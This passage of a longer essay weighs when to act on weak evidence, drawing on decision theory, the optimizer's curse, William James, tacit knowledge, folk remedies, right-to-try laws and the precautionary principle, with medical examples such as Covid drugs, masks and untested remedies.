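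Vickers and colleagues show how demanding the requirement for statistical significance can be. They imagine a tool for predicting prostate cancer that does well in a study of 600 men and would spare about nine in every 100 a biopsy. Showing that its advantage was significant would take four or five times as many men. If the men wanted a biopsy at a 7.5% risk rather than 10%, the study would need about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. Meanwhile, doctors would have to keep doing the extra biopsies. Altman and Bland describe a real case, that of clot-dissolving drugs, in which such caution was harmful.

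Vickers and colleagues add that people often call for more research in order to avoid a decision, as happened with tobacco and pollution. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies animal advocacy, argues that a study's weakness is a reason to be less confident in its conclusion, but not to believe the opposite. If a flawed experiment suggests that one campaign reduces meat-eating by 3% more than another, its flaws may persuade us that the real difference is nearer 0.1%, but someone who has to fund one of the two should still choose the first. Leaving an outcome out of the comparison because the evidence about it is poor is itself a speculative judgement.

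Claxton's rule needs an exception. Dakin and Wordsworth describe a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear, in which steroids seemed to cost only £347 per additional child cured. But the probability that they helped at all was 65% at best, and on a broader measure of health they did slightly worse than the placebo. Adopting a drug nationally takes money and effort, and so does withdrawing it later. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that in such a case it may be better to allow the drug only within further research. This doesn't really contradict the decision-theoretic view, because an expected result should include the money and effort needed to change course. A parent who can stop giving a remedy tomorrow has less reason to hesitate than a health service that has trained thousands of staff to provide it.

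### A trial that looked promising

Manski gives the example of a Chinese trial from the start of the Covid pandemic. It tested lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of HIV drugs, in patients with severe disease. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that there was "no benefit". American treatment guidelines then described the trial as negative.

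Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have seen these results as suggestive evidence for the drugs. Favouring standard care when the evidence is uncertain makes sense if that care works well, but in early 2020 no standard treatment for Covid did. He is right that "no benefit" was a bad description of six fewer deaths per 100. But later that year RECOVERY, a far larger British trial, found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, so this alone doesn't show that Manski's reasoning was wrong, but it does raise the question of how much benefit a doctor should have expected from the drugs.

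### When the probability is itself uncertain

All of this assumes that the person deciding can name a probability, but often they can give only a range. Even a study may leave a range that enrolling more patients would not eliminate. If a fifth of the patients drop out and half of the rest recover, the recovery rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on what happened to those who dropped out.

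When the evidence fits several hypotheses, researchers often choose one and carry on as if it were true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is unnecessary because one can consider the whole range of hypotheses, accept none of them, and still make a reasonable decision by choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

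*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) applies this to a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient's probability of illness is above or below the treatment threshold. The doctor should compare the midpoint of the possible range with the threshold. In our first example, suppose the credence could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Acting is worse than doing nothing by 0.8 if the credence is 0.1, and better by 4 if it is 0.5. Acting therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, which agrees with the midpoint rule, since 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.17.

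Acting on the midpoint of a range of credences is only as reasonable as the range itself. A person who claimed to know nothing would use a range from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, and would try every crank remedy whose promised benefit was greater than its harm. To avoid this, they must rule out some credences as unreasonably high, which takes some knowledge of how often such remedies work. Some people think that in certain cases nobody can do even this, and that the choice should then depend on the worst possible outcome of each option.

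### Why the most attractive estimate is probably too high

The main objection to the decision-theoretic view is that, without good studies, the numbers are guesses, and the guesses that look best are often the most wrong. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky raised this objection to choosing charities by calculating how much good each dollar does. He imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who wildly guesses that the same $1,000 would save two lives if it went to medical research. A person who simply compared the two estimates would let the child drown.

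The threshold formula has the same weakness. Suppose someone selling a diet says it cures every cancer. If we put the gain at 10,000 and the harm of trying it at 10, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A large enough promise will bring the threshold below the buyer's credence, however doubtful they are. In an extreme version, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if the victim refuses.

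Estimates can mislead even when nobody is exaggerating. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described the optimizer's curse, using an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value are right on average but have a typical error of one unit. According to the page *Optimizer's curse*, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. The effect grows with the number of options, and the best-looking of a hundred useless remedies would appear to be worth about 2.5.

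The disappointment is smaller when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their original paper, reported that it falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and that the person then picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two units, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had given much smaller disappointments, because of an error in the simulation.)

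If all the estimates are equally shaky and there is no reason to favour any option in advance, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it won't be as good as it looks. This overestimation changes the decision when some estimates are much shakier than others, or when the person has to compare an inflated benefit with a harm they know fairly accurately. Both situations are common when the evidence for a remedy consists of stories.

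### Shrinking an estimate towards the base rate

Smith and Winkler, like Karnofsky, would remedy this by combining each estimate with what we would have expected before seeing it. Online ratings are a simple example. Most people would prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, matched this preference by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Scored the same way, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would get 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would get 4.70.

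The general formula is

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × base rate

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the estimate is. To find it, take the square of how much treatments of this kind typically differ from one another, and divide it by the sum of that figure and the square of the estimate's typical error. (This assumes that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution.)

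To illustrate the adjustment with invented numbers, suppose that treatments for back pain reduce it by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that individual treatments typically differ from that average by 1 point. Friends' stories suggest that the herbal tablets reduce pain by 4 points, but this figure could easily be wrong by 3. A decent trial suggests that an exercise programme reduces it by 1.5 points, with a typical error of 0.5.

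For the tablets, w is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the adjusted estimate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85. For the exercises, w is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 1.3. The tablets looked almost three times as good as the exercises before the adjustment, but now they look worse. If they also caused stomach trouble as unpleasant as 1 point of pain, the adjustment would turn them from a clear gain into a small loss, and the best decision would be not to take them.

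The same adjustment applies to the Covid trial. Its figures imply a typical error of about 5.9 percentage points in the difference between the death rates. If drugs developed for other diseases have no effect on deaths on average, and typically raise or lower the death rate by about 2 points, then the weight on the trial is only about 0.1, and the apparent reduction of 5.8 points shrinks to 0.6. A doctor with nothing better to offer could still reasonably have used the drugs, but she should not have expected much, and a modest risk of serious side effects would have been enough reason not to use them.

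A credence needs the same treatment, and the 15% for the herbal tablets has already had it. Someone who relied only on their friend's recovery might have put it at 60%, and the action threshold can't correct that mistake.

This answers the worry about wild promises as long as our credence falls fast enough when the promise grows, and Karnofsky shows that it can. If our experience suggests that actions have values around 0, typically differing from 0 by about 1, and someone claims a value of X with a possible error as large as X itself, then the adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1). Bigger promises should therefore move us less. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

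This result depends on the bell-shaped distribution, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Toby Ord, a philosopher who replied to the post, doubted that this assumption was right for such cases. He pointed out that some health programmes in poor countries are so cost-effective that they may pay for themselves. Medicine also has a few treatments, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, whose effects are far beyond the ordinary range. Under a distribution that allows for these, a person should still discount most of a large claim, but should not ignore it if there is reasonable evidence for it.

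Ord's main reply was that Karnofsky had found a fault in calculating expected value from raw estimates, not in maximising it. Karnofsky largely agreed that he was not arguing against the goal, but he thinks adjusting the estimates is usually too hard to do by formula. I think Ord is right about the principle and Karnofsky is right to worry about how people apply it. Most people who say "what have I got to lose?" about an untested remedy have not asked how often such remedies work.

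The formula for the value of information suggests that people who act on raw estimates can still have reason to investigate a popular idea sceptically when its estimated value is very high, although Karnofsky claims they would not. If a government is spending heavily on trying to control the weather, H includes everything else that the money could have done, so it would be worth paying a good deal to find out whether the method works. Karnofsky is more persuasive about incentives. If donors reward whoever reports the highest estimate, charities have a strong incentive to publish impressive figures and hide the details, and so do sellers of untested remedies.

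### Where the base rate comes from

The adjustment depends on numbers that people can dispute. In the back-pain example, the tablets ranked below the exercises because we assumed that treatments typically differ by only 1 point. If they typically differed by 3, w would rise to 0.5 for the tablets and 0.97 for the exercises. The adjusted estimates would be 2.25 and about 1.5, so the tablets would rank higher. Two people can therefore share a base rate and still choose differently, because one of them thinks remarkable treatments are more common. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, accepts that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse but questions where the probabilities would come from. Manski similarly thinks that Bayesian methods make sense when the starting probabilities have a credible foundation, which he thinks they often lack.

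For medical treatments, researchers have given a partial answer by counting how often new treatments beat old ones in trials. But the right comparison group is often unclear. A herbal tablet for back pain could belong with herbal remedies, with painkillers, or with things that friends recommend, and each group may have a different success rate. It is usually best to try two or three plausible groups and see whether the decision changes. There is no need to settle which group is right unless it does, in which case the decision is close and more information is most useful.

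Karnofsky's solution is to rely on judgement. He believes that his brain draws on far more experience than he could put into a formula, and that writing down only the parts he can justify would often make his estimate worse. He admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what he wants. To guard against this, he says openly when a judgement is an intuition, so that others can challenge it.

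## The case for trusting experience

Karnofsky worried that relying on intuition could be an excuse for believing what one wants. The philosopher William James thought that wanting something to be true is sometimes a legitimate reason to believe it. He was defending religious faith, but his argument applies to any urgent choice that evidence can't settle. Other defenders of experience argue that doctors, patients and whole communities have evidence that no study has recorded, some of which can't be written down.

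### James's conditions

In *The Will to Believe*, a lecture published in 1896, James argues that our feelings may decide between two hypotheses when the choice is live, forced and momentous, and "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds".

James calls a choice between two hypotheses a live option when both strike the person as real possibilities. He expected his Protestant audience to take seriously the choice between agnosticism and Christianity, but not an invitation to follow the Mahdi. Whether an option is live depends on the person, so homeopathy may be a real possibility for someone who grew up with it but not for a chemist.

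An option is forced when you can't avoid choosing. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because someone who puts off the decision is going without it. If the choice is to go out with your umbrella or without it, you can stay at home, so that option isn't forced.

An option is momentous when the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision can't be reversed. James's example is an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. A chemist's choice to spend a year testing a hypothesis is trivial, because if the results are unclear, the chemist has lost only the year.

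James's main argument is that we have two aims when we form beliefs, to gain truth and to avoid error, and that they can conflict. A person could avoid error completely by believing nothing. Clifford, who held that nobody should believe anything on insufficient evidence, put avoiding error first. James compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James thinks the fear of being fooled is a feeling, as hope is, and sees no proof that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. Someone who refuses to choose can lose as much as someone who chooses wrongly. A man who never proposes because he isn't certain the woman will turn out to be an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

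Like James, decision theorists say that waiting is a choice, but he applies this to belief rather than action because he measures belief by willingness to act. He says that anyone who forbids us to believe in religion also forbids us to act as we would if we believed. This may be true of a religious life, but it isn't true of most remedies. A person can take a herbal tablet while thinking it has a 15% chance of working, so they can try it without relying on James's defence of belief.

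### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James is most persuasive about beliefs that affect whether they come true. In another essay in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), he describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap he has never tried. If the climber is confident, he will probably jump well. If he waits for evidence that he can do it, he will end up jumping exhausted and trembling, and fall. Friendship is similar, since people tend to like those who trust them first. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on each other, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up.

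Suppose a confident climber clears the gap 80% of the time and a frightened one 40% of the time. The climber should try to be confident, but certainty that he will succeed would be unjustified, since even confident climbers fall one time in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes reason to think a claim true from reason to bring oneself to believe it. In its example, aliens will destroy humanity unless Clifford takes a pill that makes him believe something without adequate evidence. He should take the pill, but taking it doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true.

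James accepts that desire has no place where our beliefs can't affect the facts, such as the movements of the stars or the events of the past. Medicine involves some facts that belief can affect and others that it can't. A patient who expects her exercises to help after a knee operation is more likely to keep doing them, but her hopes can't change which chemicals a tablet contains. If her confidence in the tablet makes her pain easier to bear, that is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the tablet would help a patient who lacked her confidence.

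### When someone could still run the study

Nobody expects a trial to settle whether God exists, but researchers could run most of the studies that are missing. If we take James's words "by its nature" strictly, he does not permit us to believe in an untested remedy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads James more generously. On its reading, the evidence only has to be lacking now, and the believer must follow it if it later favours one side. This fits his concern with choices that can't wait. James says that scientific questions almost always can wait, and that it makes no difference to most of us whether we have a theory of X-rays. But he is talking about spectators, not patients. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton University teaching notes on the lecture, points out that any choice of the form "do this now or don't" is forced.

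Even on the generous reading, most remedies fail one of the other conditions. A person with back pain can try the tablets next month, so the option isn't momentous. A patient with avian flu faces a live, forced and momentous option. But James is defending belief when the evidence favors neither side, which is seldom true of remedies. If only one in ten herbal remedies works, the evidence leans against the tablets before anyone has tested them. They may still be worth trying, but James gives us no reason to think they work.

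James's permission therefore covers little here beyond beliefs that help to make themselves true and the occasional urgent case where the evidence is evenly balanced. The philosopher John Hick objected that it is a licence for wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that James's conditions prevent this, but the person who wants to believe also judges whether they are met. James thought most people lacked caution, not faith. He said that it would be wrong to preach his doctrine to a popular crowd, and that he was addressing academic audiences who had become too timid to believe anything.

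### Knowledge that nobody has written down

James also suggested that some people respond to evidence better than they can explain. He asked what law forbids him to benefit if he can guess right while his neighbour is still waiting for proof. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and said that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

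If Polanyi is right, a nurse who can't explain her judgement may still have good grounds for it. *When Nurses Worry* (2025), an analysis of how nurses use the word "worry", notes that they can be concerned about a patient when no vital sign or test result shows a problem. We need tests to find out how often such judgements are right, but we can't dismiss them just because the nurse can't explain them.

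The American physician Mark Tonelli, a critic of evidence-based medicine, argues that clinical experience and reasoning from mechanism are different kinds of knowledge from trial results, not weaker evidence of the same kind. A trial shows the average result for a group, but a doctor has to decide how to treat one person. Tonelli thinks doctors should weigh research, experience, their understanding of the disease and the patient's goals, without ranking them in advance.

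*Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that a successful trial shows a treatment helped some of the people who took part, but we need other evidence to know whether it will help anyone else. The researchers Petticrew and Chalmers reply that this evidence may be easy to find. Following an earlier suggestion by the neurologist Peter Rothwell, they would assume that a trial's results apply elsewhere unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

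Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, argues that research itself depends on tacit knowledge. For example, physicists who repeat a colleague's experiment rely on skills that the written instructions leave out. This is a good argument against the idea that studies could replace judgement entirely. But physicists soon find out whether their apparatus works, while a doctor who treats an illness that usually passes by itself may never find out whether her treatment did anything, however skilled she feels.

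Doctors' tacit knowledge also has mixed origins. *10 years of mindlines* (2015) reviews research that followed a study by Gabbay and le May, who watched British general practitioners at work and found that they rarely consulted research or written guidelines. The doctors relied instead on what Gabbay and le May called "mindlines", shared habits of practice that came from their training, their colleagues, their patients, brief reading and drug company representatives. A doctor who can't say where a conviction came from can't tell whether she learned it from her patients or from a drug company representative.

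### Cassava

The best-known example of a practice that works for reasons its users can't explain is the way people in the Amazon prepare cassava. *Tradition is smarter than you are*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, quotes a long account of it from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Cassava is a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, but bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people slowly. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

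Henrich imagines a mother who tries to save time by only boiling her cassava roots. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and diarrhoea, so her family would seem well. Years later, they would develop swollen necks or nerve damage, and she would have no reason to blame the cassava. She would have kept them safe by following a custom she didn't understand instead of trusting her own experience. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the methods for preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa.

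Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are following custom blindly. The early, laborious steps of preparing cassava have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step is only a wait. Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relied on, told them by email that the wait gives the bread a better texture and a sourdough taste that people prefer. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because they already made bread that way. To test this, they suggest giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait to see which they like.

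The African comparison is also open to question. A forum post, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests that the Tukanoans may have evolved to clear cyanide from the body more efficiently, but it offers no evidence. Henrich is at least right that shortcuts are dangerous. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food safety opinion, reports that boiling or frying fresh cassava usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

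Even if Mercier and Morin are right, the Tukanoans' custom protected them from a danger they didn't know about. But if people waited because the bread tasted better, they were safe only because the tastier bread also happened to contain less cyanide. We can't expect the same luck with a herbal remedy, since a pleasant taste is no sign that it works.

A custom can also be useful when the belief behind it is false. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder bone and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that if this worked, it did so by making their choice of place random, so the caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. A hunter could have good reason to follow the cracks without having any reason to think they showed where the caribou were.

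### Why bad traditions survive

The age of a custom is evidence in its favour only if a bad custom would probably have died out. A bad custom is more likely to die out if it concerns a staple food than a remedy, since a community whose daily food made everyone quickly and obviously ill would surely change it. Even so, a slow poison can go unnoticed for centuries, as with cassava.

Henrich found that women in Fiji avoid the most toxic species of fish during pregnancy, though they gave him different reasons or none. Some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. By contrast, *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, a study of pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape, describes taboos on fish, potatoes and peaches, based on supposed dangers that no research has established. Some of these women were sure they had seen the harm themselves,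 and both sets of taboos probably feel much the same to the women who follow them.

Useless remedies can spread better than good ones. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built a mathematical model in which sick people copy remedies they see others using. In their main example, a sick person using a remedy wins converts at a rate of 12 a year, and an untreated illness lasts two months on average. If nobody gave up on a remedy, each user of a useless one would win about two converts, while each user of one that cured people in a month would win only one, because they would stop demonstrating it sooner.

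People give up on useless remedies faster, and the model allows for this. But if they are slow to give up, perhaps because the remedy is customary, a useless or even harmful remedy can still spread fastest. Good remedies do better when people keep using them after they recover, or when the illness keeps coming back.

Selective storytelling can also make a treatment seem more effective than it is. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compares Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet with the results of a clinical trial. After six months, 93% of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing at least 10 kg, while 27% of the people in the trial had lost that much. This gap can arise without anyone lying, if people whose diets fail don't write reviews.

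Some traditional medicine was excellent. De Barra and colleagues mention West African healers who used smallpox scabs to immunize people, and the malaria drug artemisinin, which came from ancient Chinese medicine. But healers' confidence is a poor guide to which remedies are good. In *Traditional and modern practitioners' perceptions on traditional medicine use in reproductive health* (2026), healers among the Khoisan of Zimbabwe describe their herbs as low-risk, while health workers there say some of the herbs cause infections when used on babies' umbilical cords.

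The cassava example therefore supports keeping a custom more than adopting one. People who have lived on a food for generations have good reason to find out what a step in preparing it does before they drop it. Someone who hears of an ancient cure for back pain has no similar reason to start taking it, because they lose little by carrying on as before.

### What patients and parents know

Patients know things about their own case that nobody else does, such as how much pain they are in and whether it feels different from last week. Campo (2006), in *Anecdotal Evidence*, recalls a doctor in a lecture audience asking whether physicians should really give "any ignorant patient" as much weight as their own training. Campo, also a doctor, thinks this scorn makes physicians miss what is wrong with people, and that patients' stories are a source of new medical ideas.

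Parents make a similar claim about their children. In *Parental intuition*, Shaw, Heath and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 parents who described knowing something was wrong before they could put it into words, and struggling to convince professionals. *Coming in hot*, a study of feverish children in English emergency departments, found that doctors typically gave parents' intuition little weight, although they said listening to parents was useful.

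A parent's intuition is sometimes right. *Parents as First Responders*, a study of families of children with a rare muscle disease, describes a mother who refused to take her daughter home from hospital because she felt something was wrong. Soon afterwards the girl's heart stopped, and staff had to resuscitate her. We don't know how many other parents have refused to leave and then found that their child was fine. But this mother had seen her daughter nearly every day of her life and could compare her condition with how she usually was, while the staff had known her only briefly.

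Doctors can reasonably act on a parent's worry even if they think the parent is probably wrong. Suppose an unnecessary night in hospital is a hundredth as bad as sending home a child who is about to collapse. Admitting the child is then justified if the chance of collapse is above about 1%, and the worry of a parent who knows the child well could easily raise the estimated chance above that.

It is much harder for a parent or patient to know what caused a recovery. A patient's knowledge of her own body is a good reason to believe her when she says that a drug makes her dizzy every time she takes it, but not when she says that a single course of tablets cured her back pain.

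### The right to choose for yourself

Some people argue that patients should be free to try an untested treatment whether or not it is likely to work. According to Pearce and colleagues, AIDS activists in the 1980s thought American drug regulation was paternalistic because it denied them the chance to take their own risks. They supported trials of new drugs, but objected to rules that excluded people who had already taken other medicines. The researchers wanted clean data, but the activists thought the rules punished patients for trying to save their own lives. The activists won some concessions.

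The same idea lies behind right-to-try laws. A patients' group, the Abigail Alliance, claimed that dying Americans had a constitutional right to experimental drugs, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007. Colorado passed the first state right-to-try law in 2014, and a federal law followed in 2018. The federal law lets people with a life-threatening illness who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial ask a company for a drug without the Food and Drug Administration's permission. The drug must have completed the first phase of testing, which is mainly meant to find a safe dose in a small number of people, and the company may refuse the request.

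The case for laws that let dying patients take unproven drugs is strongest when the patient has little to lose and will bear the consequences herself. But the argument is about who should decide, and it is just as good whether the drug has a 1% or a 60% chance of working. Such a law therefore gives her no reason to expect the drug to help. Weak evidence for the drug also doesn't by itself entitle anyone to forbid it.

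Confusing the right to use a treatment with evidence that it works can harm the people the law is meant to help. If a clinic tells patients they have a right to its treatment, some will think it works. They can't make a free choice unless someone tells them how little is known, and the seller has little incentive to do so. Patients with other options have more to lose, because they may give up a treatment that works.

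James, too, defended only the right to believe "at his personal risk". That right doesn't cover Clifford's shipowner, who risked other people's lives, or a parent who gives an untested herb to a baby. The parent may still be justified, but only if the likely benefit to the baby outweighs the possible harm.

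## The case for letting the worst outcome decide

A real possibility that everyone on board would drown was enough reason for Clifford's shipowner to pay for repairs, even without proof that the ship would sink. The precautionary principle makes this a general rule for possible grave harms.

Waiting for studies can be riskier when a possible harm is already under way than when it means leaving a patient alone. If a factory is already pouring an untested chemical into a river, the fish may be dead by the time anyone proves that the chemical is poisonous.

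### A weak and a strong form

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection. A government can still refuse to act because the measure costs too much or the threat seems far-fetched.

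The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) goes much further. If an activity threatens any harm to health or the environment, however small, "precautionary measures should be taken", and whoever proposes the activity has to prove that it is safe. The statement also drops the condition that measures be cost-effective.

Suppose one laboratory study suggests that a new pesticide harms bees. Under the Rio wording, officials can't wait for proof, but they may decide that a ban would cost farmers too much. Under the Wingspread wording, they must act, and the manufacturer has to show that the pesticide is harmless. When there are no studies at all, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Even with data, harmlessness is hard to show. If 300 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular injury, the drug may still injure one user in a hundred, because at that rate all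 300 would escape injury about 5% of the time.

### Choosing without probabilities

The action threshold requires a credence, or at least a range of credences. Some people think we often have no reasonable way to name one, and that we should look only at the possible outcomes.

One rule for doing this is minimax: choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Another is minimax regret, the rule that Manski favours, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Without probabilities, regret is simply how much worse off we are than if we had known the truth. The two rules disagree about the remedy from the earlier example, which brings a gain of 10 if it works and a harm of 2 if it doesn't:

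| Option | Result if it works | Result if it doesn't | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the remedy | 10 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who follows minimax does nothing, because the worst possible outcome is then 0. Someone who follows minimax regret tries the remedy, because the most they can regret is a loss of 2, while doing nothing could mean missing a gain of 10.

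Minimax can lead to absurd decisions, even though it sounds prudent. Take a patient with avian flu who will die unless oseltamivir works. The worst outcome if he takes the drug is that he dies after a bout of nausea, while the worst outcome if he refuses it is that he dies without the nausea. Strictly applied, minimax rules out the drug, although it is his only chance of survival.

Minimax regret avoids this mistake, but it still favours crank remedies that promise a great deal. It can also change its ranking of two options when a third is added. Suppose the patient with the remedy in the table could also have an injection, which is worth 11 if the remedy doesn't work and −5 if it does. The largest regrets are now 13 for the remedy, 11 for doing nothing and 15 for the injection. Under this rule, he should try the remedy if the injection isn't available and do nothing if it is, even though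 he doesn't want the injection.

The philosopher John Rawls thought minimax was reasonable only in unusual circumstances, when we can't estimate the probabilities, we care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something intolerable. The shipowner comes close to these conditions, since he would lose little by repairing the ship. A person with back pain doesn't, because relief would matter to them and a stomach ache is tolerable.

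### Harms that cannot be averaged out

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, should decide the matter whatever the possible benefits. A gambler who loses his last coin can't win it back, because he can't place another bet.

Ordinary losses can be averaged over many tries. If a drug kills one patient in every 10,000 and saves ten, a health service that treats a million people can expect 100 deaths and 1,000 lives saved. But suppose each use of some technology has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. After 10,000 uses, the chance that it has done so is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. No later gains can make up for the loss, because nobody would be left to benefit. Because the risk accumulates even when each use looks reasonable by itself,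 Taleb and colleagues want us to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

Evidence is also less useful here. People usually learn from a disaster and prepare for the next one, but they can't do that after one that kills everyone. Taleb and colleagues argue that a person who distrusts climate models should worry more, because the less we know, the more room there is for an extreme result.

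They apply the principle only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because an accident does its damage locally, but would put severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread. They leave individuals free to risk everything they own.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite cost, not just a very large one, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. This leaves a gap in the argument, because refusing a technology might also lead to ruin. A modified crop could conceivably prevent a global famine, for example, and then both using it and refusing it have an infinite expected cost, so we can't compare them. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of natural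 variations over three billion years. This may answer the objection for natural risks, but with a new technology somebody still has to judge whether the risk is probable enough to count as genuine.

Repeated use also doesn't make ruin nearly certain if the danger shrinks fast enough. If the chance of disaster starts at one in 10,000 and halves with each use as engineers learn, the total risk never exceeds two in 10,000, however often people use the technology.

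The advice to add up repeated risks is sound even without infinities, and it applies to individuals too. If one untested remedy in a thousand causes liver failure, a person can reasonably consider one safe enough to try, but someone who tries fifty has about a 5% chance of liver failure.

### Forbidding everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects people from its side effects, but the delay may kill patients whom the drug would have saved. The delay therefore "raises threats of harm to human health", in the words of the Wingspread statement, and the regulator must take precautions against it too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice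 only some of the risks, and can picture a patient injured by the drug more easily than one who never gets it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He points out that any version of it has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. He then requires the precaution to be proportional, which involves two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that whoever uses a version of the principle to justify a precaution must check that the same version doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

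Suppose we adopt the version "if an activity could plausibly cause a catastrophe, take steps to prevent it". This supports cutting greenhouse gas emissions over several decades, since unchecked warming could plausibly be catastrophic and a gradual switch to other energy sources probably wouldn't be. It doesn't support banning all fossil fuels tomorrow, because a sudden loss of transport and fertiliser could plausibly cause a famine. If we replaced "could plausibly cause a catastrophe" with "could conceivably cause harm", the principle would rule out every precaution, which is Sunstein's objection.

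Steel's repair partly works, but people can still argue about what counts as plausible or catastrophic. His most useful requirement is that both sides must meet the same standard of evidence. Someone who accepts a laboratory study as proof of danger can't demand a randomised trial before admitting that the precaution has dangers too.

### Masks in 2020

In the spring of 2020, doctors and social scientists argued about whether the public should wear masks. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and her colleagues invoked the precautionary principle in favour of masks in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid et al., BMJ, 9 April 2020). They admitted that the trials were inconclusive. One review had pooled ten trials of masks against flu and found 22% fewer infections, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of about half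 to a rise of a fifth. As far as Greenhalgh and her colleagues knew, nobody had run a trial of cloth masks in the general public.

Covid, meanwhile, was a deadly disease with no vaccine or known treatment. People could pass it on for up to two and a half days before they had symptoms, and surgical masks seemed to block the virus-carrying particles in laboratory tests. Greenhalgh and colleagues also used an anecdote about a choir practice attended by 60 people, of whom 45 caught Covid and two died. Masks were simple and cheap, so the public had little to lose by wearing them and might benefit.

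Their best point was that even a weak measure can matter a lot in an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 1.1 others on average. After ten rounds, there will be about 2.6 times as many new cases per round as at the start. If masks cut transmission by a tenth, each person infects 0.99 others, and the number of new cases slowly falls.

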